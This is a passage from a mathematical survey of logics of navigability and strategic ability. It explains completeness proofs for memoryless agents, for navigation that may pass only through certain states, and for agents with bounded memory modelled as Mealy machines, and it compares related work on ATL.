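- a wormhole w(A, B) for any sets of views A and B. All the wormholes look alike, so together they form a single class, and no view names that class.

There is an action (A, B) for each statement A ▷ B in X whose two sides are disjoint. The agent has to play this action twice, once to enter the wormhole and once to leave it:

Δ(u, (A, B)) = {w(A, B)} if u ∈ A,

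Δ(u, (A, B)) = B if u = w(A, B),

Δ(u, (A, B)) = {sink} otherwise.

This definition has a small gap. If X contains no statement with disjoint sides, the system has no actions, but a transition system must have at least one. Adding an action that always leads to the sink solves the problem and does not affect the rest of the proof.

As an example, take the three views x, y and z. Let X contain {x} ▷ {y}, {y} ▷ {z} and only those other statements that follow from these two by the axioms. There are twelve statements with disjoint sides, and four of them belong to X, so the canonical system has four actions:

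| Action | Leads into its wormhole from | Leads out of its wormhole to |
|---|---|---|
| ({x}, {y}) | x | y |
| ({x}, {y, z}) | x | y or z |
| ({y}, {z}) | y | z |
| ({y}, {x, z}) | y | x or z |

Suppose a memoryless agent wants to get from x to z. It must choose one action for all wormholes. To get out of a wormhole it entered from x, it needs one of the first two actions, and either may take it to y. From y it can only enter a wormhole that it needs one of the last two actions to leave, and there its chosen action leads to the sink. So {x} ▷ {z} is false, as it should be.

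An agent with perfect recall does not have this difficulty because it remembers which action it has just played, so it always knows which wormhole it is in. It can play ({x}, {y}) twice and then ({y}, {z}) twice.

Every statement A ▷ B in X is true in the canonical system. If A and B are disjoint, an agent that always plays (A, B) gets from A to B in two moves. If A ⊆ B, the agent starts at the goal. Otherwise, A and B overlap, but A also contains views outside B. Then X contains A \ B ▷ B by Monotonicity, and this statement is true by the disjoint case. The same strategy works from all of A, since an agent that starts in the overlap is already at the goal.

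### Why only one wormhole is passable

For the converse, suppose that a memoryless strategy s leads from a set E to a set G in the canonical system. We must show that E ▷ G belongs to X.

The wormholes form one class, so s prescribes the same action, say (A, B), in all of them. This action leads from the wormhole w(A, B) into B and from every other wormhole into the sink, so the agent can get through only w(A, B).

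The agent can get through w(A, B) only once, because the only way in is to play (A, B) in a state of A, and the agent comes out in B, which shares no state with A. Whatever it plays next takes it to the sink, either directly or through another wormhole. The same thing happens to an agent that starts outside A.

If E ⊆ G, then E ▷ G is a case of Reflexivity. Otherwise, consider any state e that is in E but not in G. The agent isn't at its goal yet, and s must take it there, which implies three things:

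- The state e is in A. Otherwise the agent would end up in the sink without ever reaching G.
- In e, the strategy s prescribes (A, B). Any other action would lead to the sink, either immediately or through the wrong wormhole.
- Every state in B is also in G. The environment can choose any state b in B as the place where the agent comes out, and from b the agent can only go on to the sink. So it must have reached its goal by the time it is in b.

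The first and third of these facts are enough for a derivation of E ▷ G from X:

1. A ▷ B, which belongs to X, because the action (A, B) would not exist otherwise.
2. A ∪ G ▷ G, by Augmentation from line 1, adding G to both sides. The right side is B ∪ G, which is just G because B ⊆ G.
3. E ▷ G, by Monotonicity from line 2. Every state of E is either in G or in A, so E ⊆ A ∪ G.

In the example with x, y and z, an agent that always plays ({x}, {y}) can get from {x, z} to {y, z}. Here E is {x, z}, G is {y, z}, A is {x} and B is {y}. Line 2 gives {x, y, z} ▷ {y, z}, and line 3 removes y from the starting set.

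So the statements true in the canonical system are exactly those in X, which completes the proof.

Deuser and Naumov say they require A and B to be disjoint only to simplify the argument. Without this requirement, a state b in B might also be in A, so the agent could enter the same wormhole again. But the environment could return it to b every time, so b would still have to be in G.

The proof for perfect recall required a growing chain of sets, with a derivation for each stage. With wormholes there is only one stage, so the derivation always has these three lines, regardless of the number of views.

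### Consequences of a single premise

The proof also yields a simple test for what follows from a given list of navigability statements. Build the same kind of system, but only with actions for the statements on the list, after removing any overlap from their starting sets. The argument about wormholes still applies, and it shows that E ▷ G follows from the list in exactly two cases:

- E ⊆ G, or
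- the list contains a statement A ▷ B such that E \ G ⊆ A and B ⊆ G.

The second condition involves only one statement from the list, so for a memoryless agent, two facts of the form A ▷ B never jointly imply a third that neither implies by itself. Transitivity and the union principle both fail for this reason, since each needs two premises.

In the small example, four of the twelve statements with disjoint sides follow from {x} ▷ {y} and {y} ▷ {z} for memoryless agents. For agents with perfect recall, two more follow: {x} ▷ {z} by Transitivity and {x, y} ▷ {z} by the union principle.

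If a memoryless agent in a finite building can get from x to y and from y to z but not from x to z, then the building must contain rooms that the agent cannot tell apart. The converse is false, because a building may have look-alike rooms that never require different actions. If the agent has perfect recall, facts about navigability never reveal that a finite building has look-alike rooms.

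## Navigation with limits on the states passed through

The statement A ▷ C does not specify which classes the agent uses on the way, so it does not show whether two memoryless strategies conflict. Deuser and Naumov therefore add a third set, B, and write A ▷_B C if a memoryless strategy takes the agent from A to C and the agent needs to consult it only in classes from B.

### What the third set records

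B must include the class where the agent starts, because the agent has to choose an action there, but it need not include the class where the agent arrives in C. In the five-room example, "always 0" leads from x through a1 to y. The agent has to choose an action in x and in a, but not in y, so {x} ▷_{x,a} {y} is true, while {x} ▷_{x} {y} is false.

A limit on the classes along the way can turn a task that a memoryless agent can do into one that requires memory. Deuser and Naumov describe a system with two look-alike rooms, here called u1 and u2:

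| State | Action 0 leads to | Action 1 leads to |
|---|---|---|
| u1 | h | b |
| u2 | h | f |
| h | u2 | u1 |

From b and f, action 1 leads to the goal, so "always 1" works from both rooms. Now suppose the agent must stay out of f. It has to play 0 in u2, and therefore also in u1, but then it only moves back and forth between h and the two rooms. An agent with perfect recall can play 0 once and then only 1, which takes it to the goal through u1 and b.

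The formal definition allows for systems in which an action has no outcome in some states. If the agent performs such an action, the system stops, so a path may be finite. A path under a strategy is maximal if it is infinite or if it ends because the prescribed action has no outcome. Let Until(B, C) be the set of all sequences of states that reach a class in C and pass only through classes in B before that. Then

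A ▷_B C is true in a system if there is a memoryless strategy s such that every maximal path under s that starts in A belongs to Until(B, C).

The definition must consider only maximal paths, because the first few steps of a successful path also form a path, which may not have reached C yet. A maximal path that ends before reaching C counts as a failure. If B contains all the views and every action always has an outcome, A ▷_B C means the same as A ▷ C.

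All three sets may be empty, and some views may belong to no state. This lets the language express that a class is empty. Nobody can arrive in an empty set of classes, so A ▷_∅ ∅ is true only if A contains no state to start from. For example, {red} ▷_∅ ∅ is true in a building without red rooms.

### Six axioms

Besides the tautologies and modus ponens, the proof system has six axioms:

- Reflexivity: A ▷_B C, where A ⊆ C.
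- Augmentation: if A ▷_B C, then A ∪ D ▷_B C ∪ D.
- Transitivity: if A ▷_B C and C ▷_D E, then A ▷_{B∪D} E, where B and D are disjoint.
- Early Bird: if A ▷_B C, then A ▷_{B\C} C.
- Trivial Path: if A ▷_∅ B, then A \ B ▷_∅ ∅.
- Path to Nowhere: if A ▷_B ∅, then A ▷_∅ ∅.

The first three axioms become Armstrong's axioms if we remove their subscripts and the condition on B and D. Reflexivity and Augmentation are sound because, as before, an agent that starts at its goal needs no strategy.

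Early Bird holds because the agent can stop when it first arrives in C. It never has to choose an action in a class of C, so one can remove those classes from B.

The last two axioms, Trivial Path and Path to Nowhere, concern empty classes. For Trivial Path, if the agent may not consult its strategy anywhere, it cannot move, so every state in A must already be in B. The classes in A \ B therefore have no states. Path to Nowhere holds because no strategy can reach an empty goal from any state, so a strategy can succeed only if there are no starting states.

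### Why disjoint strategies combine

Suppose that s₁ leads from A to C through B, that s₂ leads from C to E through D, and that B and D have no class in common. Deuser and Naumov combine them into one memoryless strategy s:

s(v) = s₁(v) if v ∈ B, and s(v) = s₂(v) otherwise.

The agent does not have to remember whether it has already visited C, because its current class determines which of the two strategies to follow.

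To show that s works, we first need to know that the actions s₁ prescribes outside B do not matter. Let s agree with s₁ on B, and follow any maximal path under s from A while it stays in classes in B but not in C.

- If the path never leaves these classes, then it is also a maximal path under s₁. But it never reaches C, which contradicts the assumption about s₁.
- If it leaves them by entering C, it has arrived as required.
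- If it leaves them by entering a class outside both B and C, then s₁ could have led the agent to the same place, since all the actions so far came from s₁. This again contradicts the assumption, because s₁ never takes the agent out of B before it reaches C.

So every maximal path under s from A reaches C through B. Since B and D are disjoint, s agrees with s₂ on D, and the same argument shows that the rest of the path, which starts in C, reaches E through D. The whole path therefore passes only through B ∪ D before it reaches E.

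In the five-room example, {x} ▷_{x,a} {y} and {y} ▷_{y,a} {z} are both true. The constraint sets {x, a} and {y, a} share the class a, so Transitivity does not apply. {x} ▷_{x,a,y} {z} is false because no memoryless strategy leads from x to z.

The axiom does apply to some other journeys in the same building. The agent can get from x to a by acting only in x, and from a to y by acting only in a. So {x} ▷_{x} {a} and {a} ▷_{a} {y} both hold, and {x} ▷_{x,a} {y} follows by the axiom.

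Disjointness is sufficient for combining two strategies but not necessary, since the strategies may prescribe the same action in a class they share. For example, "always 0" leads to y from both x and z, and both routes pass through a. To derive {x, z} ▷_{x,z,a} {y} from the axioms, one can instead divide the journey at a, into {x, z} ▷_{x,z} {a} and {a} ▷_{a} {y}.

### Laws that follow

In the plain language for memoryless agents, Monotonicity had to be an axiom. Here it follows from Reflexivity and Transitivity. If A′ ⊆ A, then A′ ▷_∅ A by Reflexivity, because the journey from A′ to A takes no steps. The empty set is disjoint from every set, so by Transitivity this journey can always come before another one, and A ▷_B C implies A′ ▷_B C. Similarly, adding a journey without steps at the end shows that the goal can be enlarged.

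One can also enlarge the constraint. If B ⊆ B′, the derivation is:

1. A ▷_{B′\B} A, by Reflexivity.
2. A ▷_B C, by assumption.
3. A ▷_{B′} C, by Transitivity from lines 1 and 2, since B′ \ B and B are disjoint and their union is B′.

This helps derive a more general form of Transitivity, in which B and D may overlap as long as their overlap lies inside the intermediate goal C.

1. A ▷_B C, by assumption.
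2. A ▷_{B\C} C, by Early Bird.
3. A ▷_{B\D} C, by enlarging the constraint. A class in B but not in C cannot be in D, so B \ C ⊆ B \ D.
4. C ▷_D E, by assumption.
5. A ▷_{B∪D} E, by Transitivity from lines 3 and 4, since B \ D and D are disjoint.

A shared class inside C is harmless because the first strategy never has to prescribe an action there. The five-room example does not satisfy this weaker condition either, because its shared class, a, is not inside the intermediate goal, {y}.

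A restricted union principle also follows. If A ▷_B C and A′ ▷_D C, with B and D disjoint, then A ∪ A′ ▷_{B∪D} C. The derivation uses Augmentation twice and Transitivity once, just as it does for perfect recall.

### A canonical system with disguised states

Deuser and Naumov proved that the six axioms are complete. Their proof cannot reuse the wormholes from the plain language, because those formed a class not named by any view. Now every state has a view, and an agent that may use its strategy only in B must not pass through any other class. The new intermediate states must therefore look like ordinary states in which the agent may choose an action.

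Let X be a maximal consistent set. A view v has states in the canonical system unless {v} ▷_∅ ∅ belongs to X. The actions are triples i = (A, B, C) of pairwise disjoint sets of views that have states, where X contains A ▷_{A∪B} C. Each view v that has states has an ordinary state, also written v, and a copy (v, i) for every action i. The copy looks the same to the agent as v, and represents a situation in which the agent has begun action i but not completed it.

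| The agent plays i = (A, B, C) in | Possible results |
|---|---|
| v or (v, j), where v ∈ A and j ≠ i | any ordinary state in C, or any copy (u, i) with u ∈ A ∪ B |
| (v, i), where v ∈ A ∪ B | any ordinary state in C |
| any other state | none, so the system stops |

The environment chooses among the possible results, so an agent that plays i must be prepared to end up in any class of A ∪ B with the action half completed.

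This example uses only the two actions i = ({x}, {a}, {y}) and j = ({y}, {a}, {z}). If the agent plays i in x, the environment may move it to (a, i), where it has to play i again to get to y. If it then plays j in y, the environment may move it to (a, j), where it has to play j again. The agent can't tell these two copies of a apart, so no memoryless strategy can choose the required action in both.

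If A ▷_B C belongs to X, it is true in the canonical system. The agent repeats a single action and arrives in at most two moves. The triple for this action is formed by removing from A and B whatever overlaps with C or with each other, and dropping the views that have no states. Early Bird and Trivial Path ensure that every nonempty starting class outside C is in B. Path to Nowhere ensures that the action has a destination.

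### From a strategy to a derivation

The converse is the hard step. Suppose that a memoryless strategy s leads from E to G through F in the canonical system. We must derive E ▷_F G from X. Deuser and Naumov again work backwards from the goal with a growing chain of sets. The version below slightly simplifies their bookkeeping.

The chain starts with G₀ = G. To get from Gₙ₋₁ to Gₙ, look for an action i = (A, B, C) that meets four conditions:

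- All of C lies in Gₙ₋₁.
- Some class in A lies outside Gₙ₋₁.
- In every class of A ∪ B outside Gₙ₋₁, the strategy s prescribes i.
- All of A ∪ B lies in F ∪ G.

If there is such an action, add A to the set, so that Gₙ = Gₙ₋₁ ∪ A. Let Kₙ be the set of classes in A ∪ B in which s prescribes i. Each stage then gives a short derivation:

1. A ▷_{A∪B} C, which belongs to X, because the action would not exist otherwise.
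2. A ▷_{A∪B} Gₙ₋₁, by enlarging the goal.
3. Gₙ ▷_{A∪B} Gₙ₋₁, by Augmentation, adding Gₙ₋₁ to both sides.
4. Gₙ ▷_{Kₙ} Gₙ₋₁, by Early Bird, which removes the classes in Gₙ₋₁ from the constraint. By the third condition, all the remaining ones are in Kₙ, and one can enlarge the constraint to Kₙ.

Transitivity can join these stages only if their constraint sets Kₙ are disjoint. They are disjoint because s is memoryless and so prescribes only one action in each class. Since each stage uses a different action, no class can belong to two of the sets. This step would fail for a recall strategy, which may prescribe different actions on different visits to a class.

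There are finitely many views, so the chain stops at a largest set G∞. Joining the stages gives a derivation of G∞ ▷_K G, where K is the union of all the sets Kₙ. By the fourth condition, K lies in F ∪ G. Using Early Bird, we can remove the classes in G from the constraint, which leaves a constraint inside F and gives G∞ ▷_F G. If every nonempty class in E lies in G∞, we also get E ▷_F G.

We must still exclude the case in which some nonempty class in E lies outside G∞. Suppose the agent starts in such a class and the environment keeps it outside G∞ for as long as possible. The environment uses a copy (v, j) only if s prescribes an action other than j in v, so that the agent will not complete j on its next move.

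If the environment can continue forever, or if the system stops, the agent never reaches G, which contradicts the assumption about s. Otherwise the agent reaches a state outside G∞ where s prescribes an action i = (A, B, C) that has outcomes, but none suitable for the environment to choose. The class of this state must be in A. C must lie in G∞, or the environment could choose a state in C outside G∞. The strategy s must prescribe i in every class of A ∪ B outside G∞, or the environment could choose a copy in a class where it does not. A ∪ B must lie in F ∪ G, or the environment could take the agent out of F before it reached G. So i meets all four conditions, and the chain should not have stopped.

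### Linear plans with intermediate constraints

Li and Wang (2016), in *Achieving while maintaining*, had independently studied the same kind of constraint for linear plans. Their motivation was that people often care about how they reach a goal, for example when they want to become rich without breaking the law. The language has ordinary propositions and a modality Khm(ψ, χ, φ), with the constraint in the middle. It is true if there is a single list of actions such that, from every state where ψ is true:

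- the list is strongly executable, so the agent cannot get stuck;
- χ is true in every state strictly between the start and the end;
- φ is true wherever the list ends.

The language can also express that a formula φ is true in every state of the system, using Khm(¬φ, ⊤, ⊥), where ⊤ is always true and ⊥ is always false. No plan can end in a state where ⊥ is true, so this formula is true only if there is no state where φ is false. Deuser and Naumov's A ▷_∅ ∅ expresses in much the same way that classes are empty.

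For linear plans, the composition law is:

if Khm(p, o, r) and Khm(r, o, q), and o is true wherever r is true, then Khm(p, o, q).

The proof appends the second list to the first. The agent's position in the combined list determines its next action, so the two lists may use different actions in the same state, and the law needs no disjointness condition. It does need a condition on the state where the two plans meet. Neither constraint applied to this state, because it was the end of one plan and the start of the other, but it lies in the middle of the combined plan.

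In the five-room example, let each view also be a proposition that is true in the states of its class. The list 0, 0 shows that Khm(x, a, y) is true, and the list 1, 1 shows that Khm(y, a, z) is true. The combined list 0, 0, 1, 1 passes through y, so it shows that Khm(x, a ∨ y, z) is true. But Khm(x, a, z) is false, because every route from x to z goes through y.

The axioms depend on which states count as passed through. Deuser and Naumov count the start, so an empty constraint allows no steps, and Monotonicity follows from Transitivity. Li and Wang count neither the start nor the end, so the constraint ⊥ allows a plan with one step. Two such plans combine into a plan with two steps, which ⊥ does not allow because it passes through an intermediate state. As a result, the laws for strengthening the start and weakening the constraint or goal do not follow from composition, and Li and Wang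 include them as an axiom.

They also need an axiom for plans that must have an intermediate state. If Khm(p, o, q) is true but Khm(p, ⊥, q) is false, then Khm(p, ⊥, o) is true. The agent cannot get to q in at most one step, so its plan has at least two steps, and the first must lead to a state where o is true.

This axiom is central to their completeness proof. When X contains Khm(ψ, χ, φ) but not Khm(ψ, ⊥, φ), the canonical system needs a two-step plan whose first step leads to a state where χ is true. The second step must not work from every state where χ is true, since Khm(χ, χ, φ) may be false. Li and Wang therefore make each state a pair consisting of a maximal consistent set and a marker that records which kind of first step leads there. The agent can perform the second step only in states with the right marker. The hard part is to show that other combinations of these steps do not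 make any unwanted formula true.

Li and Wang left open whether an algorithm can decide which formulas of their logic are satisfiable, meaning true in some state of some system. Demri and Fervari (2023) report in *Model-Checking for Ability-Based Logics with Constrained Plans* that Yanjun Li found such an algorithm in 2017. Areces and colleagues determined the exact complexity of this problem for Wang's basic logic without intermediate constraints, but left the version with constraints for future work.

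## Navigation with a fixed amount of memory

Most real agents can remember some things but not everything. To model such agents, Deuser and Naumov return to plain navigability and count the memory a journey requires. They write A ▷_n B if an agent with at most n memory states can get from A to B. The subscript here is a positive whole number, whereas in the logic of constraints it is a set of classes.

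### Agents as machines

The agent is a Mealy machine, which George Mealy described in 1955 as a way to design circuits. It has a finite set of memory states, including a starting state, and two functions. Both take the class the agent currently observes and its current memory state. The action function gives the action to perform, and the transition function gives the next memory state.

A path of a machine is like a path under a strategy, except that it also records the memory state at each step, beginning with the starting one. Then

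A ▷_n B is true in a system if there is a machine with at most n memory states whose paths from A all visit B.

A machine with only one memory state always performs the same action in the same class, so it is a memoryless strategy. In the five-room example, {x} ▷_1 {z} is therefore false. But {x} ▷_2 {z} is true because of this machine, which starts in memory state 1:

| Memory state | In x | In a | In y | In z |
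|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | play 0, stay in 1 | play 0, stay in 1 | play 1, go to 2 | play 0, stay in 1 |
| 2 | play 1, stay in 2 | play 1, stay in 2 | play 1, stay in 2 | play 1, stay in 2 |

This is the earlier plan of playing 0 until the agent has seen y and 1 from then on.

A journey and its return can require different amounts of memory. Deuser and Naumov (2018), in *Navigability with Bounded Recall*, describe a maze of seven rooms in which a machine with one memory state can get from room a to room g. Getting back from g to a requires two memory states, because the route passes through two rooms that look alike but require different actions.

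A machine with one memory state can still have a long and complicated table of responses, because the number of memory states measures only what the agent has to carry over from the past. Deuser and Naumov illustrate this with an experiment on chimpanzees by Inoue and Matsuzawa. A screen shows the numbers 1 to 9 in nine positions. When the chimpanzee touches the 1, it disappears and white squares cover the other numbers, which the chimpanzee must then touch in numerical order. For one fixed arrangement of the numbers, a single memory state is enough, because the remaining squares show how far the task has progressed and the correct response to each screen can be built into the machine.

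One chimpanzee, Ayumu, could do the task without knowing the arrangement in advance. There are 9! = 362,880 arrangements, and Deuser and Naumov's machine for the whole task has one memory state for each, plus a starting state. A smaller machine would be enough, because the screen still shows where the 1 was and the machine only has to store the order of the other eight squares. This takes 8! = 40,320 memory states. Fewer would not be enough, because all the arrangements with the 1 in a given position look the same after the first touch but require different touches from then on.

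### Four axioms

Besides the tautologies and modus ponens, the proof system has four axioms:

- Reflexivity: A ▷_n A.
- Augmentation: if A ▷_n B, then A ∪ C ▷_n B ∪ C.
- Composition: if A ▷_n B and B ▷_k C, then A ▷_{n+k} C.
- Monotonicity: if A′ ▷_n B, then A ▷_n B, where A ⊆ A′.

Composition is the new principle. It is sound because a machine m₁ with n memory states that leads from A to B can be combined with a machine m₂ with k memory states that leads from B to C. The combined machine has all n + k memory states and starts in the initial memory state of m₁. It follows the table of m₁ except in the columns for classes in B, where it plays the action m₂ would play from its initial memory state and moves to the same memory state m₂ would. After that it follows m₂ and never returns to the memory states of m₁.

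The combined machine reaches C for the same reason that the combined strategy does in the proof of Transitivity. In the five-room example, m₁ is "always 0" and m₂ is "always 1". Combining them gives the machine in the table, which differs from m₁ only in the entry for y.

For perfect recall, Monotonicity follows from Reflexivity and Transitivity. Here the same derivation gives a weaker result. Getting from A to a larger set A′ takes no steps, but even an agent that does nothing has one memory state, so A ▷_1 A′ and A′ ▷_n B give only A ▷_{n+1} B. Monotonicity is therefore needed as an axiom to obtain A ▷_n B.

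Composition with a journey of no steps is useful in another derivation, which shows that extra memory never hurts. If n < m, then:

1. A ▷_n B, by assumption.
2. B ▷_{m−n} B, by Reflexivity.
3. A ▷_m B, by Composition, since n + (m − n) = m.

The union principle also returns, in a form that adds the memory bounds. If A ▷_n C and B ▷_k D, then A ∪ B ▷_{n+k} C ∪ D. The derivation again uses Augmentation twice, then Composition, which adds the two numbers. In the earlier six-state system, where no memoryless strategy led to g from both p and q, a second memory state is enough because the agent only has to record where it started.

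### From states to bits

People usually measure memory in bits, and m bits have 2^m possible states. If one plan uses m₁ bits and the next uses m₂, then by Composition the combined plan needs at most ⌈log₂(2^m₁ + 2^m₂)⌉ bits.

If both plans use m bits, the sum is 2^m + 2^m = 2^(m+1), so m + 1 bits are enough. If one plan uses m bits and the other uses fewer, the sum lies between 2^m and 2^(m+1), so the combined plan again takes m + 1 bits. The agent uses the extra bit to record which plan it is following. The two plans can share the remaining bits because the agent never follows both at once.

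For long chains of plans, counting memory states gives a tighter bound than counting bits. Eight memoryless plans in a row need at most eight memory states, which fit in three bits. Adding one plan at a time and rounding up to whole bits after each step would give a bound of seven bits.

### Why the bound cannot be lower

Many combined journeys need fewer than n + k memory states. If A ⊆ C, for example, the agent can get from A to C without memory, however much memory it needs to get from A to B. But Deuser and Naumov prove that, whatever n and k are, no number smaller than n + k is enough in every system.

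For given n and k, they lengthen the earlier row x, w₁, y, w₂, z, which is the case n = k = 1:

x, w₁, …, wₙ, y, wₙ₊₁, …, wₙ₊ₖ, z

All the w's still look alike, and every wrong move still leads to a sink. Action 0 leads from x to w₁ and from y to wₙ₊₁, and in each state wᵢ, action i leads to the next state in the row.

A machine with n memory states can get from x to y by counting. It plays 0 in x, then 1, 2, and so on up to n in the indistinguishable states, moving to a new memory state each time. A machine with k memory states can get from y to z the same way.

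Any machine that gets the agent from x to z must take it through all n + k look-alike states. Let qᵢ be the machine's memory state when the agent is in wᵢ. If the machine has fewer than n + k memory states, then qᵢ = qⱼ for some i ≠ j, by the pigeonhole principle. The agent then has the same observation and memory in wᵢ and wⱼ, so it performs the same action in both. But wᵢ requires action i and wⱼ requires action j, so in at least one of them the agent goes to the sink. The machine must therefore have at least n + k memory states.

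### Passages of different lengths

The four axioms are also complete. The canonical system for a maximal consistent set X again has one recognisable state for each view, plus a sink. In the memoryless proof, a wormhole between two sets was a single state. Here each statement A ▷_n B in X gets a passage of n states, and all the states in these passages look alike.

A passage of length n has n + 1 actions that no other passage uses. The first leads from any state in A into the passage. Each of the next n − 1 leads from one particular state of the passage to the following one, and the last leads from the end of the passage to whichever state in B the environment chooses. In any other state, each of these actions leads to the sink.

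If A ▷_n B belongs to X, it is true in the canonical system, since a machine with n memory states can get through the passage by counting. For the converse, suppose that a machine with at most n memory states leads from E to G. We must derive E ▷_n G from X.

A passage is passable if the machine, placed at the passage's first state in some memory state, would reach the other end. To do so, it must perform the right action in every state of the passage, and no two passage states have the same right action. Since all passage states look alike, the machine's action depends only on its memory state. Every state of every passable passage therefore requires a different memory state, so the total length of the passable passages is at most n. This extends the earlier pigeonhole argument to all the passages that the machine could use.

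The rest of the proof works backwards from the goal. Let G₀ be G. To get from Gᵢ₋₁ to Gᵢ, add the starting set A of every passable passage whose exits B all lie in Gᵢ₋₁. Count each passage only at the first stage where its exits are all covered, and let tᵢ be the total length of the passages counted at stage i. Each stage gives a derivation:

1. Each passage counted at this stage comes from a statement A ▷_m B in X, where m is its length.
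2. Joining these statements by the union principle gives a single statement. It leads from the union of their starting sets to the union of their exits, and its subscript is tᵢ.
3. Gᵢ ▷_{tᵢ} Gᵢ₋₁, by Augmentation, adding Gᵢ₋₁ to both sides.

As before, the chain stops at a largest set G∞. Composition joins the stages into G∞ ▷_t G, where t is the sum of all the tᵢ. (If there are no stages, G∞ is G, and Reflexivity is enough.) Each passage counts only once, so t is at most n. Extra memory never hurts, so G∞ ▷_n G. If E ⊆ G∞, then E ▷_n G follows by Monotonicity.

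As in the earlier proofs, the machine cannot succeed from a state of E outside G∞. Every passage it can get through from there has an exit outside G∞, and the environment can choose such an exit every time.

### Memory as a budget

The same construction works for any finite list of statements. Build a system that has passages only for the statements on the list. The proof then shows that E ▷_n G follows from the list exactly when we can select some of the statements so that

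- their subscripts add up to at most n, and
- without their subscripts, they imply E ▷ G by Armstrong's axioms.

The selection may be empty if E ⊆ G. So n is an upper limit on the sum of the subscripts of the premises used. Suppose the list is {x} ▷_2 {y}, {y} ▷_1 {z} and {x} ▷_4 {z}. Then {x} ▷_3 {z} follows from the first two statements, but {x} ▷_2 {z} does not follow from the list.

The subscript of a premise needs to be counted only once, even if several routes use that premise. For example, given {p} ▷_1 {r}, {q} ▷_1 {r} and {r} ▷_5 {s}, deriving {p} ▷_6 {s} and {q} ▷_6 {s} separately and then joining them gives {p, q} ▷_12 {s}. Joining the routes at r first gives {p, q} ▷_2 {r} and then {p, q} ▷_7 {s}, which has a smaller subscript.

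With a budget of 1, the agent can use at most one premise, and its subscript must be 1, which is the earlier test for memoryless agents. With an unlimited budget, only the second condition remains, which gives Armstrong's axioms. Deuser and Naumov present the two earlier systems as these extremes, treating memoryless strategies as machines with one state and recall strategies as machines with infinitely many.

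In a finite system, an agent never needs infinitely many memory states. It only has to remember the set of states it might be in. We can treat these sets as the states of a larger system, in which the agent always knows where it is, and in a finite system such an agent needs no memory to reach a goal. So if the original system has N states, a machine with 2^N memory states can do whatever an agent with perfect recall can. In an infinite system, finite memory may not be enough. Suppose the environment shows the agent an arbitrary number m, and the agent must then wait exactly m steps in rooms that look the same before it acts. An agent with perfect recall can always do this, but any given machine with finite memory fails for some m.

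### An algorithm for validity

The canonical system for a maximal consistent set is infinite, because Reflexivity alone requires a passage of every length. But refuting one formula φ takes only the statements A ▷_n B that occur in φ, and these need only finitely many passages. Every unprovable formula is therefore false in some finite system.

Deuser and Naumov conclude that an algorithm can decide whether a formula φ is valid. The algorithm runs two searches at once, one through all possible proofs for a proof of φ, and the other through all finite systems for one where φ is false. It can test φ in a finite system because there are only finitely many machines of each size to try, up to renaming their memory states. One of the two searches must eventually succeed.

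The canonical systems also give a more direct way to test whether φ is valid. If φ contains s different statements, there are 2^s ways to choose which of them get a passage. Each choice defines a system, with an extra action that always leads to the sink so that no system lacks actions. The formula φ is valid exactly when it is true in all 2^s systems.

### Remembering only the last few observations

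Another way to limit memory is to let the agent remember only its most recent observations. Thomas Ågotnes and Dirk Walther took this approach in 2009 in a version of alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) with bounded memory. *Tableau-based decision procedures for logics of strategic ability in multi-agent systems* (2008) also defines strategies that depend on the last n states, but only as a technical device for its proofs. It describes finite automata as the more realistic notion of finite memory.

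The difference between remembering recent observations and using a Mealy machine matters when the agent has to remember something for a long time. *Approximating Perfect Recall when Model Checking Strategic Abilities* (Belardinelli, Lomuscio and colleagues, 2022) describes a shell game in which a player sees where the ball is, waits m steps while it is hidden, and then guesses. A player who remembers only the last n observations can be sure of winning only if n is greater than m. A Mealy machine needs just one memory state for each shell, however long the wait.

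*Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems* gives an example in which no fixed number of observations is enough. The system passes through a blue or a red state and then stays in a third state for an unpredictable time, after which the agent must choose the colour it saw. A machine with two memory states can do this, but an agent that keeps only the last k observations no longer has the colour in its window if the wait lasts k steps. The paper also proves that a finite machine can imitate any fixed-window strategy, so machines are strictly more general.

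Belardinelli and colleagues, who are comparing sizes, nevertheless call the two notions orthogonal. A strategy that uses the last n observations may respond differently to every possible sequence of them. The number of sequences grows exponentially with n, so a machine that imitates such a strategy may need exponentially many memory states.

Deuser and Naumov point out that none of the properties listed by Ågotnes and Walther resembles Composition. No law of this kind can hold for agents that remember only their last few observations. Suppose that a corridor of L rooms leads from x to y, another corridor of L rooms leads from y to z, and all these rooms look the same. The agent must play 0 in every room of the first corridor and 1 in every room of the second, and any mistake leads to a sink. The agent can complete each half of the journey without memory. But in the last room of either corridor,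 an agent that remembers its last L observations remembers only look-alike rooms, so it can't tell which corridor it is in. It needs to remember at least L + 1 observations, and L can be arbitrarily large, although a machine needs only two memory states whatever the value of L.

### Finite memory for several agents

*Alternating-time temporal logic with finite-memory strategies* (Vester, 2013) uses the same kind of machine as Deuser and Naumov but gives one to each member of a coalition. Vester shows that under imperfect information every additional memory state makes some new goal achievable. In his example, a player must wait for k rounds and then act, and all the game's states after the first look alike to the player. The smallest machine that can do this has k memory states.

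For a coalition, finite memory may not be enough even in a finite system. In another of Vester's games, two players form a team against a third, who can send each of them one signal. The third player chooses when to signal, and can signal both players in the same round or the second player one round after the first. A player who receives the signal after round v has to recite the v-th step of a certain computation, symbol by symbol. The team incurs a penalty if the two recitations are inconsistent.

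After the signal, a player observes nothing new, so its memory state at that moment determines the whole recitation. With k memory states, a player can therefore recite at most k different steps. If the computation goes on forever without repeating, the team needs infinite memory to be sure of winning. For a single agent, remembering which states are possible is enough, but here each player's success also depends on what the other has observed.

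Of these ways to limit memory, only Deuser and Naumov's had a completeness theorem when their article appeared in 2020. Ågotnes and Walther list valid principles for their logic without proving that the list is complete. Vester instead studies how to check whether a formula is true in a given system, as do Belardinelli and colleagues. Deuser and Naumov expect that linear plans of limited length would obey laws similar to their own. They leave coalitions for future work, including those whose members share a limited memory.

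## Alternating-time temporal logic and its information and memory variants

Navigability concerns a single agent whose goal is to reach a place. Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) also covers groups of agents who act at the same time, and goals such as keeping something true forever. Its central formula, ⟨⟨A⟩⟩γ, means that the agents in a set A, called a coalition, have strategies that together make γ true, whatever the other agents do.

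### Several agents acting at once

ATL describes concurrent game structures, which have a finite set of agents, a set of states, and propositions that are each true or false in a given state. In each state q, every agent a has a nonempty set d(a, q) of available actions. All k agents choose their actions α1, …, αk at the same time, and a transition function o then gives a single next state, o(q, α1, …, αk).

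In *Comparing Variants of Strategic Ability*, Bulling and Jamroga give the example of two robots that push a carriage from opposite sides around a ring with three positions. In each round, each robot either pushes or waits. They are equally strong, so the carriage moves only if exactly one of them pushes.

| Carriage at | Both push or both wait | Only robot 1 pushes | Only robot 2 pushes |
|---|---|---|---|
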